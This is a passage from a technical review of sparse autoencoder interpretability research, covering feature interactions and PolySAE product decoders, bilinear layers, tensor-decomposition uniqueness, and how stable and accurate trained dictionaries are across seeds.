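Σ_{i<j} (vᵢ ∘ vⱼ) ẑᵢẑⱼ,

where each vᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This covers all 1.25 billion pairs of atoms without a separate parameter for each. Koromilas and colleagues also fit products, but inside the dictionary's decoder.

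The second model reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. By size, the linear part made up 95.5% of its correction and the products made up 4.5%. The linear part is not evidence that features interact, because adding a linear function of the code is the same as changing the SAE's atoms. Claflin had also restricted the SAE to its 250 strongest code entries, which probably left more for the linear part to correct.

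Training everything together reduced the error by 41%. Claflin then put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much its outputs changed. The linear part alone reduced this change by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Adding the products to the linear part therefore improved the reduction by just one percentage point, though Claflin stresses that they used only 3% of the parameters.

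Interactions can be strong when they occur even if their average contribution is small, as the worked example showed. The products Claflin fitted may also differ from interactions between the true features, because the SAE's atoms may be merged.

In a further experiment, on later computation, Claflin trained another SAE on the product part and selected one of its 7,500 atoms for its response to texts that varied in formality and emotion. Setting this atom to different values changed the model's scores for formal and emotional words in a non-additive way (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). The evidence is modest because it comes from one selected atom and a few short word lists. The model also computes these scores after all the later layers, so the result doesn't show that formality and emotion multiply in layer 16.

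The same distinction applies to crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. A crosscoder can reconstruct every layer and still leave out how its features interact between layers. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −2. The neuron outputs 3 for the first alone, 0 for the second alone and 1 for both. Comparing such contributions can show which features are likely to interact in the neuron, but those features may still add in the layer that supplies them.

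### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may need several directions. A network might arrange the days of the week around a circle, with s for how strongly the text concerns a weekday and θ for which day it is:

x = a s cos θ + b s sin θ.

The strength s and the angle θ interact, because the cross derivative is −a sin θ + b cos θ, which is never zero if a and b are independent. The interaction disappears if we treat the plane as one two-dimensional feature, or if we describe it by the coordinates s cos θ and s sin θ, which add.

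An SAE may not reveal the plane. With one atom for each day, it can reconstruct every activation using a single active atom. With atoms along a, b and their negatives, reconstruction usually takes two active atoms, and if a and b are perpendicular, the L1 penalty is also higher. The seven day atoms would look like separate features, although they all lie in one plane.

Under the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, two models with the same outputs must share this plane up to a linear map. A linear map can turn a circle into an ellipse, so it is safer to claim that certain activations lie in a plane than that they form a circle.

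## Dictionaries that model products directly

An ordinary SAE can represent a product only by giving it a separate atom, and that atom's label doesn't show which features were multiplied. Koromilas and colleagues designed PolySAE so that the decoder can multiply entries of the code instead. PolySAE could then represent "Starbucks" as "star", "coffee" and their product. Related methods search for products in activations or extract them directly from a network's weights. A method that can represent an interaction may still find the wrong features, and researchers disagree about whether a compound such as "Starbucks" has parts at all.

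### How PolySAE builds a product

PolySAE keeps the usual linear encoder and changes only the decoder, which first turns the code ẑ into a list of weighted sums,

p = Uᵀẑ,

and then reconstructs the activation as

x̂ = β + C₁p + λ₂C₂p² + λ₃C₃p³,

where the powers apply to each entry of p separately. For GPT-2 small, the dictionary has 16,384 atoms and p has 768 entries, but only the first 64 entries go into the squared and cubed terms. Training chooses λ₂ and λ₃ along with the matrices. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE.

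Each atom i has its own row uᵢ in U, and its linear effect has the direction C₁uᵢ. Expanding the squares also gives every pair of atoms a product direction,

2λ₂C₂(uᵢ ∘ uⱼ),

where ∘ multiplies the first 64 entries of the two rows one by one. The cubed term similarly covers triples. With 16,384 atoms there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to store separately, so they all share the 64 columns of C₂, which we can call output vectors. After each training step, a correction makes the columns of U orthonormal, which means that they are perpendicular and have length one.

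To see how this could produce Starbucks, let z₁ be the strength of "star" and z₂ the strength of "coffee", and suppose that two columns of U give

p₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  p₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then p₁² − p₂² = 2z₁z₂. If λ₂ = 1 and the output vectors are c/2 and −c/2, the squared term equals c z₁z₂, as in the running example. When only "star" or only "coffee" is active, the two squares cancel, so the squared term adds nothing along c.

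One column cannot represent the product z₁z₂ alone, because p₁² = z₁²/2 + z₂²/2 + z₁z₂ also contains each feature's square. Curvature and interaction are therefore hard to tell apart in PolySAE. If "star" and "coffee" both had curved effects in the same direction but didn't interact, a single column could fit the curves approximately, but it would also add a product term.

As before, squares in the decoder also allow linear mixing, and PolySAE's non-negative codes don't prevent it. With u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and u₂ = z₂, the running example becomes

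x = a u₁ + (b − a) u₂ + c u₁u₂ − c u₂²,

which PolySAE can represent exactly. Sparsity favours the original features, because u₁ is active whenever either of them is, but reconstruction does not. The uniqueness theorems for polynomial maps don't help either, because PolySAE confines the product directions of all pairs to 64 dimensions.

### What the experiments measured

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of making the code sparse (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). Every dictionary had 16,384 atoms, with k = 64. They tested how well a single atom could classify texts in six tasks, such as recognising a language or the sentiment of a review. PolySAE's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was on average about eight percentage points higher than that of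 the ordinary SAEs.

The advantage is smaller when the classifier can use five atoms. These are averages over the three kinds of sparsity:

| Language model | SAE, one atom | PolySAE, one atom | SAE, five atoms | PolySAE, five atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

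PolySAE seems to concentrate information about a topic in fewer atoms, which is useful for labelling. On Gemma, the largest of the four models, the advantage nearly disappears with five atoms.

It is less clear that the products cause the improvement. PolySAE can copy any ordinary SAE, so the best PolySAE must reconstruct its training data at least as accurately as the best SAE. But PolySAE's error on new text was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, which suggests that training doesn't find the best solution. The factored decoder and the orthonormal columns also change how training proceeds. On GPT-2 small, adding orthonormality to a low-rank polynomial decoder raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9. The ablation doesn't include a linear decoder with the same factorisation, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the products.

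Koromilas and colleagues also compared how strongly atoms responded to texts from different classes. The distance between the distributions was about 2 to 10 times larger for PolySAE, but it depends on the code's arbitrary scale. Doubling every entry in the code doubles the distance, and the decoder can compensate by halving its linear atoms and quartering its product directions. The paper doesn't describe putting the two kinds of code on a common scale, so the probing scores are better evidence.

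To check whether the products merely reflect how often features occur together, they compared the length of each pair's product direction with the number of tokens on which both atoms were active. The correlation was 0.06. For the ordinary SAE, they used the covariance of the two code entries instead of the length, and the correlation was 0.82.

Covariance averages over all tokens, so it rises when two atoms are active together more often. A product direction is a weight, like c in the running example, and can be large however rare the pair is. We would expect a low correlation from real interactions, but random weights would also give one. The data contain little evidence about pairs that rarely occur together, but PolySAE still gives them a product direction because all pairs share the same 64 output vectors. Koromilas and colleagues single out strong products between rarely paired atoms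 as especially interesting, but the data constrain these products least.

Some of the products look meaningful. On the word "Starbucks" in a sentence about espresso, the active PolySAE atoms included one for "star" and one for "coffee" and "tea", while the ordinary SAE had an atom for company names such as Apple and Google. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with a noticeable product direction on how well sample texts matched the concept the two atoms suggest together. It scored 8,550 of them (12%) above 0.9. The researchers report no ratings for pairs without a noticeable product for comparison. Texts in which "surgery" and "transgender" are both active would probably fit the combined concept even if the two features only added.

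The steering test has a similar gap. For 27 compounds taken from PolySAE's own examples, the researchers added the two linear atoms to GPT-2's activations and measured how highly the model ranked the compound as the next token. PolySAE's atoms raised the rank in 230 of 324 trials and lowered it in three. They beat the SAE's atoms for 21 of the 27 compounds. GPT-2 completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL" when given PolySAE's atoms for "Canada" and "oil", and with "Trans Mountain pipeline" when given the SAE's.

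In this test, Koromilas and colleagues added only the sum of the linear atoms and left out the product direction. The result therefore shows that PolySAE's linear atoms are useful for steering, although the paper presents it as evidence about interaction directions. If anything, the result suggests that GPT-2's later layers can form the compound from a sum.

### What orthonormal columns do and don't determine

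Koromilas and colleagues say that orthonormality "removes rotational ambiguity". In the linear term it does not. If R is any rotation, we can replace U with UR and C₁ with C₁R, and the new columns are still orthonormal. Since

C₁R(UR)ᵀ = C₁RRᵀUᵀ = C₁Uᵀ,

every linear atom stays the same. For GPT-2 small, the 704 columns that appear only in the linear term can rotate freely among themselves. This is harmless for anyone reading the atoms, because none of them changes.

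The squared term, however, defines a symmetric matrix of coefficients for the products ẑᵢẑⱼ for each coordinate of the activation. All these matrices share the columns of U as eigenvectors, and the entries of the output vectors are their eigenvalues. Finding the shared eigenvectors is called joint diagonalisation. If the output vectors are all different and none is zero, the 64 columns are unique up to order and sign. If two output vectors are equal, the two corresponding columns can be rotated in the plane they span without changing the squared term.

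Orthonormality is often unnecessary for this, because the squared term is also a three-way tensor, a block of numbers with three indices. Decomposing a tensor means writing it as

T = Σᵢ aᵢ ⊗ bᵢ ⊗ cᵢ,

where each term multiplies every entry of aᵢ by every entry of bᵢ and of cᵢ. Kruskal's theorem from the 1970s gives a condition for this decomposition to be unique. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest k for which every k of them are linearly independent. As *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states the theorem, a decomposition with R terms is unique, up to order and scale, if

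2R + 2 ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c.

Matrices have no comparable guarantee. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) points out that a matrix decomposition is unique only for rank one or under strong conditions such as orthogonality. With a third index, the decomposition can be unique under weaker conditions, even when it has more terms than dimensions. If the vectors in all three lists are in general position in d dimensions, R can be as large as 1.5d − 1, or 1,151 for d = 768.

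In PolySAE's squared term, aᵢ and bᵢ are the same column of U, and cᵢ is its output vector. Linearly independent columns have a Kruskal rank of R, so the condition reduces to k_c ≥ 2, which means that no output vector is zero and no two are parallel. To see what happens otherwise, let the squared term for two features be e₁z₁² + e₂z₂².

| Output vectors | Another exact description | Do orthonormal columns rule it out? |
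|---|---|---|
| Not parallel | None | Not needed |
| Opposite, e₂ = −e₁ | e₁(5z₁ + 4z₂)²/9 − e₁(4z₁ + 5z₂)²/9 | Yes |
| Equal, e₂ = e₁ | e₁(z₁ + z₂)²/2 + e₁(z₁ − z₂)²/2 | No |

PolySAE needs opposite output vectors to represent a pure product, so orthonormality helps in the Starbucks example. In general, Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes. However, parallel vectors always leave an alternative decomposition unless another constraint excludes it, because uniqueness requires all three Kruskal ranks to be at least two, according to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009).

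Orthonormality also limits which products PolySAE can represent. Suppose "star" (z₁) multiplies with "coffee" (z₂) in one direction and with "film" (z₃) in another. The coefficient matrices for z₁z₂ and z₁z₃ don't commute, so they can't share a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. With only these three atoms, the squared term therefore can't represent both products exactly. A larger dictionary can extend the columns over other atoms, but this introduces products involving those atoms. This is a significant restriction because a product term would be most useful for features that combine with many others.

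All of these results take the code as given, so they determine U for a particular set of features but not the features themselves. PolySAE could still learn a separate Starbucks atom and leave the product at zero, or replace an on-off feature with its XOR with another feature. Comparing training runs with different seeds would show whether PolySAE learns the same atoms and products each time, but Koromilas and colleagues don't do this.

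### Products in weights and activations

A network that multiplies by design makes the products easier to find. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which compute

y = P((Wx) ∘ (Vx)).

A bilinear layer has no nonlinearity other than multiplication, and it performs almost as well as the gated layers in current language models. For any output direction w, the output is w·y = xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from w and the layer's weights alone. Q gives the exact coefficient of every product of two inputs, including pairs that never occur together in the data. If Q has orthonormal eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, the output is also a weighted sum of squares, Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

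In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output atom that responds to negation and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. The atom depends mainly on products between input atoms for negation and input atoms for negative sentiment. Neither group has much effect without the other, so the circuit behaves like an AND gate. The two largest eigenvalues of Q were 0.62 and −0.66, and the corresponding squares alone correlated with the atom's activity at 0.66. The team selected this circuit as a clear example.

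A product of two features should give nearly equal and opposite eigenvalues. As in the Starbucks example, z₁z₂ is a difference of squares, and the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two features. The eigenvectors here therefore blend "negation" with "negative sentiment", even though they describe the computation accurately. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors need not correspond to single concepts, partly because they have to be perpendicular. In image classifiers, the leading eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs, but eigenvectors that are stable across runs can still blend features.

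The input and output atoms in the language experiment came from SAEs, so the weights determine how given features multiply, but not which features to use. The layer also computes the products itself, so the two features may just add in the activation that enters it.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applies the same kind of multiplication to activations from ordinary networks. Each entry of the autoencoder's code is a product of two projections of the activation x, (l·x)(r·x), and the autoencoder reconstructs every product xᵢxⱼ of two activation coordinates instead of x itself. Unlike PolySAE, which multiplies learned features, a bilinear autoencoder multiplies coordinates of the activation, so even a feature that only adds to x produces products. A good fit is therefore not evidence that features interact in g. The method also loses the sign of the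 activation, because x and −x have the same products.

Its advantage is that researchers can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. On a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the complete maps from input to reconstruction were over 99% similar across seeds. Matching individual code entries between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties gave scores of only 0.5 to 0.6. But even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

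*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on Qwen 3.5. When autoencoders differed only in sparsity penalty, their individual entries agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces those entries spanned agreed by more than 90% if the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues suggest asking which decomposition is easier to interpret instead of which is true. That is reasonable for describing a subspace, but it gives up the claim that a particular entry is a feature of the network.

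### Is a compound one feature or several?

Koromilas and colleagues argue that a compound concept should be explained by its parts and their product. A large enough SAE could learn "administration", "administrators" and "Starbucks" as separate atoms, but its atoms would not show how the network forms one from another. Products make that structure explicit and allow many compounds to share the same parts. Ordinary SAEs provide some evidence for this view. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) showed that a second, smaller dictionary can often approximate an SAE atom as a sparse mixture of more basic ones. Because those mixtures are sums, they are stronger evidence for parts than for products.

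The opposing view is that a compound is a separate feature. Starbucks has a headquarters, a logo and competitors, none of which follow from "star" and "coffee". The product direction c would have to store everything specific to the brand, so calling it a product of the two words would explain little. Giving the compound its own atom reflects that the network has learned something new. The argument also applies to idioms such as "kick the bucket", but it is much weaker for "not good", whose meaning follows from a rule that works for many adjectives.

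The product account also predicts that the brand direction c is present whenever "star" and "coffee" are both active, even on a token about a film star drinking coffee. PolySAE's squared term depends only on the code entries for those two features, so the decoder adds c in both cases. The term therefore can't distinguish Starbucks from a mere mention of both any better than an ordinary SAE's two atoms can. Researchers could test the prediction by collecting tokens like the film star example and checking whether the activations contain c. If c appears only when the text concerns the company, the product is the wrong description and a separate atom is better.

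Graded feature strengths can also help distinguish the two accounts. If the strengths of "star" and "coffee" vary independently, the product account predicts a component along c that grows with z₁z₂, while the account with a single Starbucks atom predicts that the activation moves along one line. If the features are only on or off, both accounts fit equally well, as the worked example showed.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a general criterion based on dictionary size and description length, which is the largest number of atoms that any input needs. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word, but describing a tree anywhere else then takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Peng and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently varied set of activations has a sparse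 additive dictionary, no dictionary that describes them exactly has a shorter description length, and any smaller one needs at least twice as many atoms for some input.

The theorem doesn't settle the Starbucks case, because it assumes that features add and that every set of K atoms occurs with richly varying strengths, where K is the description length. A product atom never occurs without its parents, so the product description fails the second condition. For the two on-off features of the worked example, the exclusive description (with separate atoms for "z₁ alone", "z₂ alone" and "both") meets the condition with K = 1, so the theorem selects the merged atom. It does so even if c = 0, as long as a and b point in different directions. The criterion therefore identifies an efficient dictionary, which may not separate the parts.

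Counting bits gives a finer comparison than counting active atoms, and *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses description length in this sense to choose between SAE explanations. If each number takes 16 bits, a new decoder atom in 768 dimensions adds about 12,300 bits to the description. Each time the new atom replaces two active atoms with one, it saves at least the 14 bits needed to name one of 16,384 atoms. Adding it therefore shortens the total description after about 900 joint occurrences. In a collection of hundreds of millions of tokens, many pairs would pass that threshold whether or not they interact.

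Products add little to the description by the same measure. PolySAE adds about 688,000 numbers to a GPT-2 small dictionary, roughly as many as 900 decoder atoms contain. If its products could replace several thousand compound atoms without increasing the error, they would give the shorter description. A fair test would compare PolySAE with an SAE that has 900 extra atoms. The result would still depend on the amount of text, even though the network stays the same, because adding an atom for a compound shortens the total description only if the compound appears often enough.

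Testing PolySAE on unseen combinations would reveal more about the network. Researchers could remove every text in which two features occur together, train PolySAE on the rest and compare its product direction for the pair with the one in the removed texts. A match would be strong evidence that the network combines the features by a general rule. A match is plausible for "not" with a new adjective but not for "star" with "coffee", because nothing in other texts determines the brand's direction. The network may therefore follow a general rule for some compounds but not for others.

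Failure would be harder to interpret, because a dictionary with poor atoms would fail this test whether or not the features multiply. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that SAEs fail on new combinations even when the features mix linearly, and they traced the failure mainly to the learned dictionary. Researchers would therefore need an additive control with a known correct answer.

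Interventions could show how later layers use the compound. Researchers could add c alone to an activation that contains neither "star" nor "coffee". If the model then writes about Starbucks, later layers use c as a feature in its own right. If c has this effect only together with a and b, the parts matter too. The steering test on GPT-2 added a and b without c, so the two experiments together would be enough to separate the effect of the parts from that of the product.

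## How stable and how accurate trained dictionaries are

One simple test of a dictionary's stability is to train it twice on the same activations, changing only the seed (the random numbers that set the starting weights), and compare the results. For ordinary SAEs, published results range from dictionaries that share 30% of their atoms to dictionaries with an average similarity above 0.8.

### How many atoms two trainings share

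Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. The order of atoms is arbitrary, so they matched the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs atoms one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They did this once with decoder weights and once with encoder weights. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

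By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of atoms with a match grew only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's atoms still had no match in any other.

Many of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other common words in formal and legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded mostly to punctuation and short connecting words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable atoms.

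Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report more stable dictionaries in *Position*, where they urge researchers to measure consistency routinely. The two experiments on Pythia-160M differ in several ways.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Share of atoms that match in encoder and decoder | Average similarity of paired decoder atoms |
| Atoms | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Activations | MLP output | Residual stream |
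| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 |

Both teams used the Hungarian algorithm, so the matching method doesn't explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose also got almost the same share when they compared each atom with its nearest neighbour instead. The choice of score explains part of the gap. Song and colleagues report that 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Together with the average of 0.82, their counts imply that more than half of the pairs exceeded 0.7, which is still more than 42%. However, Song and colleagues didn't require the encoder weights to agree.

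Dictionary size and sparsity probably explain some of the remaining difference. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs share fewer atoms as the dictionary grows and as k rises. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms and chose the most stable setting for each architecture, which for TopK was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect, because longer training increases sharing and Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens.

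The two papers report opposite results on which architecture is more stable across training runs. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty share more atoms than TopK SAEs. On Pythia, Song and colleagues found the reverse, with an average similarity of only 0.47 for the L1 version. Many atoms in their L1 dictionary were hardly ever active, which may partly explain the low average. TopK also did better in their synthetic test, which had 16 features in eight dimensions. Its atoms matched the true features at 0.97, against 0.63 for the L1 version. The lower score is close to chance, because in eight dimensions a random direction has an average similarity of almost 0.7 to the nearest of 16 others.

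Atoms that activate more often are more stable. In the Pythia TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, atoms active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. Product atoms are rarer than their parents, but this does not necessarily make them unstable. The product in the earlier example is active on 0.01% of tokens, or 100 times per million, and atoms in that range averaged 0.84.

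A dictionary can have low stability even when it recovers the true features well. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 atoms for 80 features. The best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but agreement between two training runs was only 0.77 because the surplus atoms differed. With 80 atoms for 800 features, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Low stability on real activations could therefore result from too many atoms or too few.

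### What changes when the dictionary grows

Even if two dictionaries of the same size agree, a larger one may contain different atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this on GPT-2 small by adding atoms from a larger SAE to a smaller one. An added atom that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that makes it worse carries information the smaller SAE already represented, which is then counted twice.

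The larger SAEs contained both kinds of atom. Of the 1,536 atoms in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Others closely resembled one atom of the smaller SAE, as we would expect if a broad atom had split into narrower ones. Some resembled several atoms, which suggests the larger SAE had recombined them.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 atoms. It broke down an "Albert Einstein" atom into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

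The parts explained 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions. Product terms could account for some of the remaining 45%. For example, if a merged atom is a + b + c, as in the worked example, and the three vectors are perpendicular and equally long, atoms for a and b would explain two thirds of it and leave c unexplained. But a rough approximation with only four parts would also leave some variance unexplained, as would atoms that have no parts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

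### When the atoms agree but the codes do not

These comparisons concern the atoms, but a reader of a dictionary also relies on the codes, which determine which atoms are active on a given token. Nelson and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that a stable dictionary can have unstable codes. Let k = 2 and start with two perpendicular unit atoms, e₁ and e₂. Then add unit atoms in the directions 2e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + 2e₂. The activation e₁ + e₂ has the code (1, 1) on the first pair and (0.745, 0.745) on the second. If codes can be negative, either pair can reproduce every activation in the plane. Two encoders could therefore share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well without ever using the same atoms.

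Interactions can create the same ambiguity. If a dictionary contains a, b, c and the merged atom a + b + c, it can represent "both features on" with either three atoms or one. When k is at least three, two training runs could produce identical atoms but differ in whether "star" is active on the word "Starbucks".

The restricted isometry property would prevent this, but checking it for every set of 2k atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets that occur in the data, where each set S consists of the atoms active on either of two randomly drawn inputs. For unit-length atoms dᵢ, they measure how far S departs from the ideal by

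R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i≠j} (dᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where i and j range over the atoms in S. Perpendicular atoms give zero, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions give about 0.10.

Their second theorem says that two SAEs which satisfy this approximate isometry condition and reconstruct every activation closely must have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. It also requires that:

- for each atom, some two active sets have only that atom in common;
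- any two atoms sometimes occur apart;
- the code strengths vary enough within each active set.

The proof here matches subspaces between the two dictionaries, as Hillar and Sommer's does, but allows them to be close rather than equal. When Nelson and colleagues formalised it in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and strengthened it.

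A product atom that always appears with its parents violates the theorem's first condition, and on-off features violate the last. A merged atom can satisfy all the conditions if its strength is graded and it sometimes appears without the others. The theorem can therefore guarantee that two training runs learn the same merged atoms.

The theorem also requires a very small reconstruction error. For k = 40, the error can be at most about 1/150 of the activation's length, even if the atoms are perpendicular. The typical error in the Pythia experiments was about 0.4 of the length, so the theorem doesn't apply to those SAEs.

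### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues modify the standard TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, so one atom can serve two opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on R(S). The multistep version, iSAE-ME, repeats the encoding five times:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Vz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − β)),

where V is a learned matrix. An atom's score can then depend on which other atoms the encoder chose in the previous round.

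The synthetic data had 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, and the real data came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. All SAEs had 4,096 atoms and k = 40. In the table, "atoms" is the average similarity of paired atoms from two trainings. "Overlap" is the number of paired atoms active in both trainings divided by the number active in at least one.

| SAE | Synthetic: error | Atoms | Overlap | Pythia: error | Atoms | Overlap |
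|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active atoms are the same in both trainings. At 0.63, about 31 are.

On the synthetic data, most of the improvement in the atoms comes from AbsTopK. The comparison favours AbsTopK because the synthetic features take both signs, and an ordinary TopK SAE would need 8,192 atoms to represent them. Most of the remaining instability in the codes comes from the encoder. Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that selects atoms one at a time for each activation. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, orthogonal matching pursuit raised the overlap from 0.49 to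 0.91, and the multistep encoder raised it further.

Of the three changes, only AbsTopK also made the SAE more stable on Pythia, raising the atom similarity from 0.81 to 0.87 and the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63. The multistep SAE reconstructed the activations best but was slightly less stable than the standard one. Matching pursuit gave a lower overlap than the SAE's own encoder (for AbsTopK, 0.40 against 0.63). The isometry penalty reduced R(S) from 0.18 to 0.11, almost the level of random directions. It raised the overlap under matching pursuit to 0.47 but lowered the overlap under the SAE's own encoder to 0.53. More stable codes didn't improve sparse probing, and accuracy was about 0.91 for all four SAEs.

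Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to optimisation. The multistep encoder's low error shows that it can represent good solutions, but different training runs seem to reach different ones. They add that 4,096 atoms may be too few. Clustering the true directions instead of spreading them evenly also lowered the multistep SAE's overlap on synthetic data, from 0.997 to 0.87, even though the features still combined only by addition.

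Interactions that the decoder can't express are another possible cause of the instability. If a dictionary has no spare atom for c z₁z₂, it has to absorb part of the product into other atoms, and two training runs could do this differently with nearly the same error. None of these experiments tests this explanation, but it would be straightforward to add products of known strength to synthetic data and measure how far the atom similarity falls from 0.999. A large drop would make interactions a plausible cause but wouldn't show that they cause the instability in Pythia. To test that, researchers could check whether the unstable atoms are mainly those whose products with other atoms improve the reconstruction.

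### Tests against known concepts

Stability is how well dictionaries agree with each other, but measuring their accuracy requires known answers. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 training sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

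Most atoms carried information about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many atoms, and probes generally needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy. Supervised probes tracked the concepts much better than the best single atoms did, unless the correlation between two labels was above 0.9.

The separation was weaker when the researchers steered the models. For each label, they took the atom most correlated with it, set it to five times its maximum strength and used probes on the last layer to measure how the log odds of every label changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended label by the total effect on the labels of other concepts. With nearly uncorrelated labels, TopK SAEs averaged 0.84 on Pythia and 0.45 on Gemma, and ReLU SAEs averaged 0.29 and 0.25. At a score of 0.45, the unintended effects total 2.2 times the intended one, but they are spread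 over seven to nine labels, so each is on average about a quarter to a third as large as the intended effect.

Steering two atoms together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This suggests that the unintended effects come from the individual atoms and not from an interaction between them. For example, an atom for "science" might partly point in the direction of positive sentiment, or later layers might link science to positive sentiment. The result doesn't show that the features add in the mixing map. Steering adds a multiple of each atom to the activation, so the two changes add at that layer by construction, and the result concerns only how later layers respond.

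### Random dictionaries and random networks

Without labels, researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easy its atoms are to describe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at once. Four kinds of SAE, each with the right number of atoms and the right sparsity, explained 67% to 73% of the variance. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. When frequencies varied as widely as they do in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three kinds of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

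They then trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with one part kept at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder atoms, another froze the encoder, and a third kept each decoder atom's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. These versions scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

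A comparison across seeds would probably reveal the third version. If two training runs each moved an atom from a different random direction towards the same feature, as far as the limit allowed, the two atoms' similarity would typically be only about 0.36. Korznikov and colleagues also observed that atoms in ordinary SAEs stay near their starting directions while the error falls. This may explain some of the unmatched atoms that Paulo and Belrose found. But most atoms in Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries can't have stayed near their starting directions, because those dictionaries agreed at 0.82.

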